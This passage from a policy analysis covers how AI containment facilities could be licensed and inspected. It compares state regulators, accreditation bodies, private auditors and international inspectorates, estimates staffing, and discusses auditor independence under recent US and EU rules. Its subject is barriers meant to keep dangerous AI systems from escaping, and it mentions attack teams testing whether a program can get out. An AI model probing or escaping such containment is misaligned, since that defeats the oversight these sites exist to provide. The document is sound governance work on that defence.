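The independence rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while the audit is under way, and from conducting an audit if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could therefore start talks about a job with the company days after signing a favourable report. The rule on impaired independence might prohibit an arrangement made in advance, but only if somebody could prove the arrangement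 existed.

SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's staff, methods and independence, and write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rule is a good one because a firm that inspects several AI sites would hold a list of weaknesses at all of them.

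No developer has to use a designated organisation. A court may treat an audit as relevant in a case about harm from AI, but not as conclusive. Earlier versions of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers a much stronger incentive. The law would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. Dropping this provision makes certification less attractive to developers, but it also prevents a private firm from selling partial protection against lawsuits.

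Another dropped provision would have created a state commission to write the standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two sets of standards, one for complying with California law and another for safety well beyond what the law requires. In the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and working groups that include engineers from rival companies help identify suitable standards. Until those groups agree on standards, two designated organisations could examine the same sandbox differently and reach different conclusions.

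### Governments and voluntary schemes

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

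These powers mainly apply to models on the market. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission's powers might therefore not extend to a facility that studied a dangerous system and never released it, although a containment licence would cover that kind of site.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models, and the US centre also writes guidance. Neither was set up as a regulator, and both depend heavily on developers' cooperation. They show that a government can employ people who can test advanced systems, but the British institute's lapse over internet access in July suggests that a state-run site needs an outside inspector too.

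In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and applies to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's existing agreement with METR gives some idea of the access this might involve. An evaluator who is present every day can see problems that staff would clean up before a yearly audit. But the company grants this access and can decline to renew it.

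| Scheme | What it covers | Compulsory? | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Yes, with audits from 2028 | None for the auditor |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor | Registration, from 2029 | Can remove an auditor |
| California SB 813 | Auditors of models and systems | No | Can end an auditor's designation |
| European Commission | Model | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
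| UK and US institutes | Model | No | None |
| White House accord | Company | No | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Company and its models | No | None |

None of these schemes licenses facilities. Auditors in Illinois and the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could look at a facility as part of their work, but no one has to approve the site before researchers bring a dangerous system into it.

### Four possible inspectors

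A government that wanted to license a few facilities could have them checked by a state regulator, a national accreditation body, private auditors or an international inspectorate.

| | Independence | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Power to stop work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Good, unless the state runs or promotes the sites | Depends on pay | Legal right of entry | Yes | Taxpayers or licence holders |
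| Accreditation body | Good | Strong on assessors, weak on AI | Needs little | Only over assessors | Mainly the assessors |
| Private auditors | Weak if the site chooses them | Probably the best | By contract | No | Usually the site |
| International inspectorate | Good in principle | Depends on members lending experts | Poor | Only under a treaty | Member states |

**A state regulator** is the only one of the four that could readily close a site the same day. It can also refuse a licence before construction. Gillum and colleagues recommend that their proposed US biosafety agency use binding rules for the riskiest work and guidance for the rest. An AI regulator could similarly inspect Tier 3 and Tier 4 sites itself and accept private certificates for the lower tiers.

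If each of four licence holders paid a fixed fee, revoking one licence would cost the regulator a quarter of its budget. Illinois avoids this by letting its agency divide the cost of running the Act among the large developers. If one leaves, the others pay more, so the agency has no financial reason to keep a bad company in the scheme. The remaining companies may object, but they would probably rather pay more than have a rival's system escape.

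**A national accreditation body** would be good at assessing the firms that inspect AI sites, but poor at inspecting the sites itself. Its staff know how to examine an inspection firm's training and records, and they could bring in AI specialists to judge the firm's technical work. They would rarely need to see a model's weights. China's accreditation service does assess laboratories directly, but it uses a national standard that has no equivalent for AI.

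**Private auditors** can pay the salaries that people with the right skills expect, but the site usually chooses its own auditor. California tells its agency to consider whether an organisation refuses payment that depends on the result, and the earlier Illinois text forbids such payment outright. Neither rule deals with repeat business. An auditor earning $2 million a year from one client knows that it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report, even though this year's fee is guaranteed.

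A regulator could solve most of that problem by collecting the money itself and assigning an auditor to each site. It could also send two teams that do not share their findings. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 8 of the flaws are the same. Together they have found 14. If the teams work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

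so about one flaw remains undiscovered. Some flaws are harder to find than others, and both teams will tend to miss those, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, two teams with almost no findings in common would be a clear warning that many flaws remain.

Using several firms also protects against a shared mistake like the one at Irregular, which affected three developers. A single firm inspecting every licensed site could overlook the same weakness at each one and wrongly judge them all safe.

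**An international inspectorate** would be most useful for reassuring other countries, which have little reason to trust a government's report on its own AI site. Like the body Garbuglia and colleagues propose for biology, it would need governments' consent. It would also need staff who could enter the most secret sites in rival countries. It would need less access and fewer people if it instead reviewed national inspectors' work, as the polio scheme does.

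The state regulator is the best candidate for the main role because it can stop work. It could hire accredited private teams to try to breach the barriers, and invite foreign reviewers to examine its methods. This would be more complicated than relying on one body, but each group would do something it is reasonably good at.

### How many inspectors would be needed

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out about 0.85 inspections per entity. Suppose a country licensed 12 AI containment sites and inspected them at the same rate:

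12 × 0.85 ≈ 10 inspections a year

If all ten inspections were like the simplest laboratory inspections, with two people on site for a day, they would take 20 person-days in total. If they were like the largest, with ten people on site for two weeks, they would take 100 person-days each, or 1,000 in total. The regulator would need about ten inspectors for that larger total if each spent 100 days a year on site and the rest preparing, training and writing reports.

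An AI site changes faster than a laboratory, so a regulator might prefer to inspect every three months. That would require 48 inspections, 4,800 person-days and 48 inspectors. The illustrative scheme also requires an outside witness for Tier 4 tests, which run continuously. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. At 1,600 working hours per person, that is about five and a half people per site, or 17 for three Tier 4 sites, which brings the total to 65 people.

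The biological inspection rate is a rough guide. It averages small laboratories with very large ones, and it reflects the programme's schedule rather than any finding that 0.85 visits a year is enough. Registered laboratories also inspect themselves every year, which leaves less work for federal inspectors. Much of a laboratory inspection follows a checklist that stays valid for years, whereas an AI inspector would have to look for new kinds of attack. Software could monitor some AI barriers continuously, though, so the regulator might need fewer people on site.

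Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each of the 65 cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the total would be $32.5 million, or about $2.7 million per site. For comparison, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year just to run an earlier version of the auditor register.

### A small pool of experts

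Finding 65 suitable people could be much harder than paying them. They would need to know how AI agents behave and how to break into well-defended computers, and most people with both skills probably work for developers or their contractors. Some would want to return to those employers, and an inspector who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to close its site.

A 12-month ban on moving between jobs at the inspectorate and at developers, like the one in the earlier California bill, would reduce this conflict but make recruitment harder. If inspectors stayed for three years on average, the regulator would need to hire about 22 a year. If all of them came from developers and had to wait a year, about 22 experts would be waiting at any time, a third as many as the regulator employed.

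A narrower rule might work better. A former OpenAI employee could inspect Anthropic's site immediately but would have to wait before inspecting OpenAI's, and inspectors who left would have to wait before joining a company they had inspected. Companies would object to a rival's former engineer seeing their secrets. The regulator could partly address this by assigning such inspectors to check the network and building, which would not require them to see training methods.

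It could also train inspectors who had never worked for a developer. Much of the job is ordinary security work, such as checking whether a cable leads outside or whether an alarm reaches the person on duty. These inspectors could handle routine visits and call in specialists for the hardest attacks. Certifying individual inspectors under a standard such as ISO/IEC 17024 would help a regulator see who was ready for which task.

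### State-run sites and rival governments

Some governments would want to run a containment facility themselves, particularly for military research. The regulator would then inspect its own government, as US officials do when they inspect federal laboratories. A minister who had promised results might pressure the regulator to keep the site open.

Applying the same tiers to state and private sites would be better than licensing only private ones, which would not stop a military service from building its own. The regulator should have a fixed budget, a head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and staff with security clearances. It should report closures to a committee of the legislature, in private if necessary. A government could also separate inspection from funding before its first AI site opens. Britain did this at Pirbright only after a leak.

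Inspections between rival governments pose a harder problem. A foreign inspector at an AI site might learn how to train a more powerful system, whereas one at a biological site might learn which viruses it holds. Governments would suspect every inspector of spying, in some cases correctly.

Foreign inspectors could examine the facility while it was still empty and had no secrets to protect. They could trace every cable, set off the alarms and let an attack team try to get a harmless test program out. They would leave once the owner brought in the real system, but on a later visit they could check seals on the network equipment to see whether anyone had changed it. They would not learn what the system could do, so they couldn't judge whether the owner had chosen the right tier.

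Inspection would work only at sites a government had declared. A country that wanted to break the rules could show inspectors an excellent Tier 4 facility and train its most dangerous system somewhere else. Computing centres large enough for such training use a great deal of electricity and specialised equipment, which makes them easier to find than a freezer of virus samples. But intelligence agencies would have to find them, and inspectors would still need permission to enter and see what the computers were doing.
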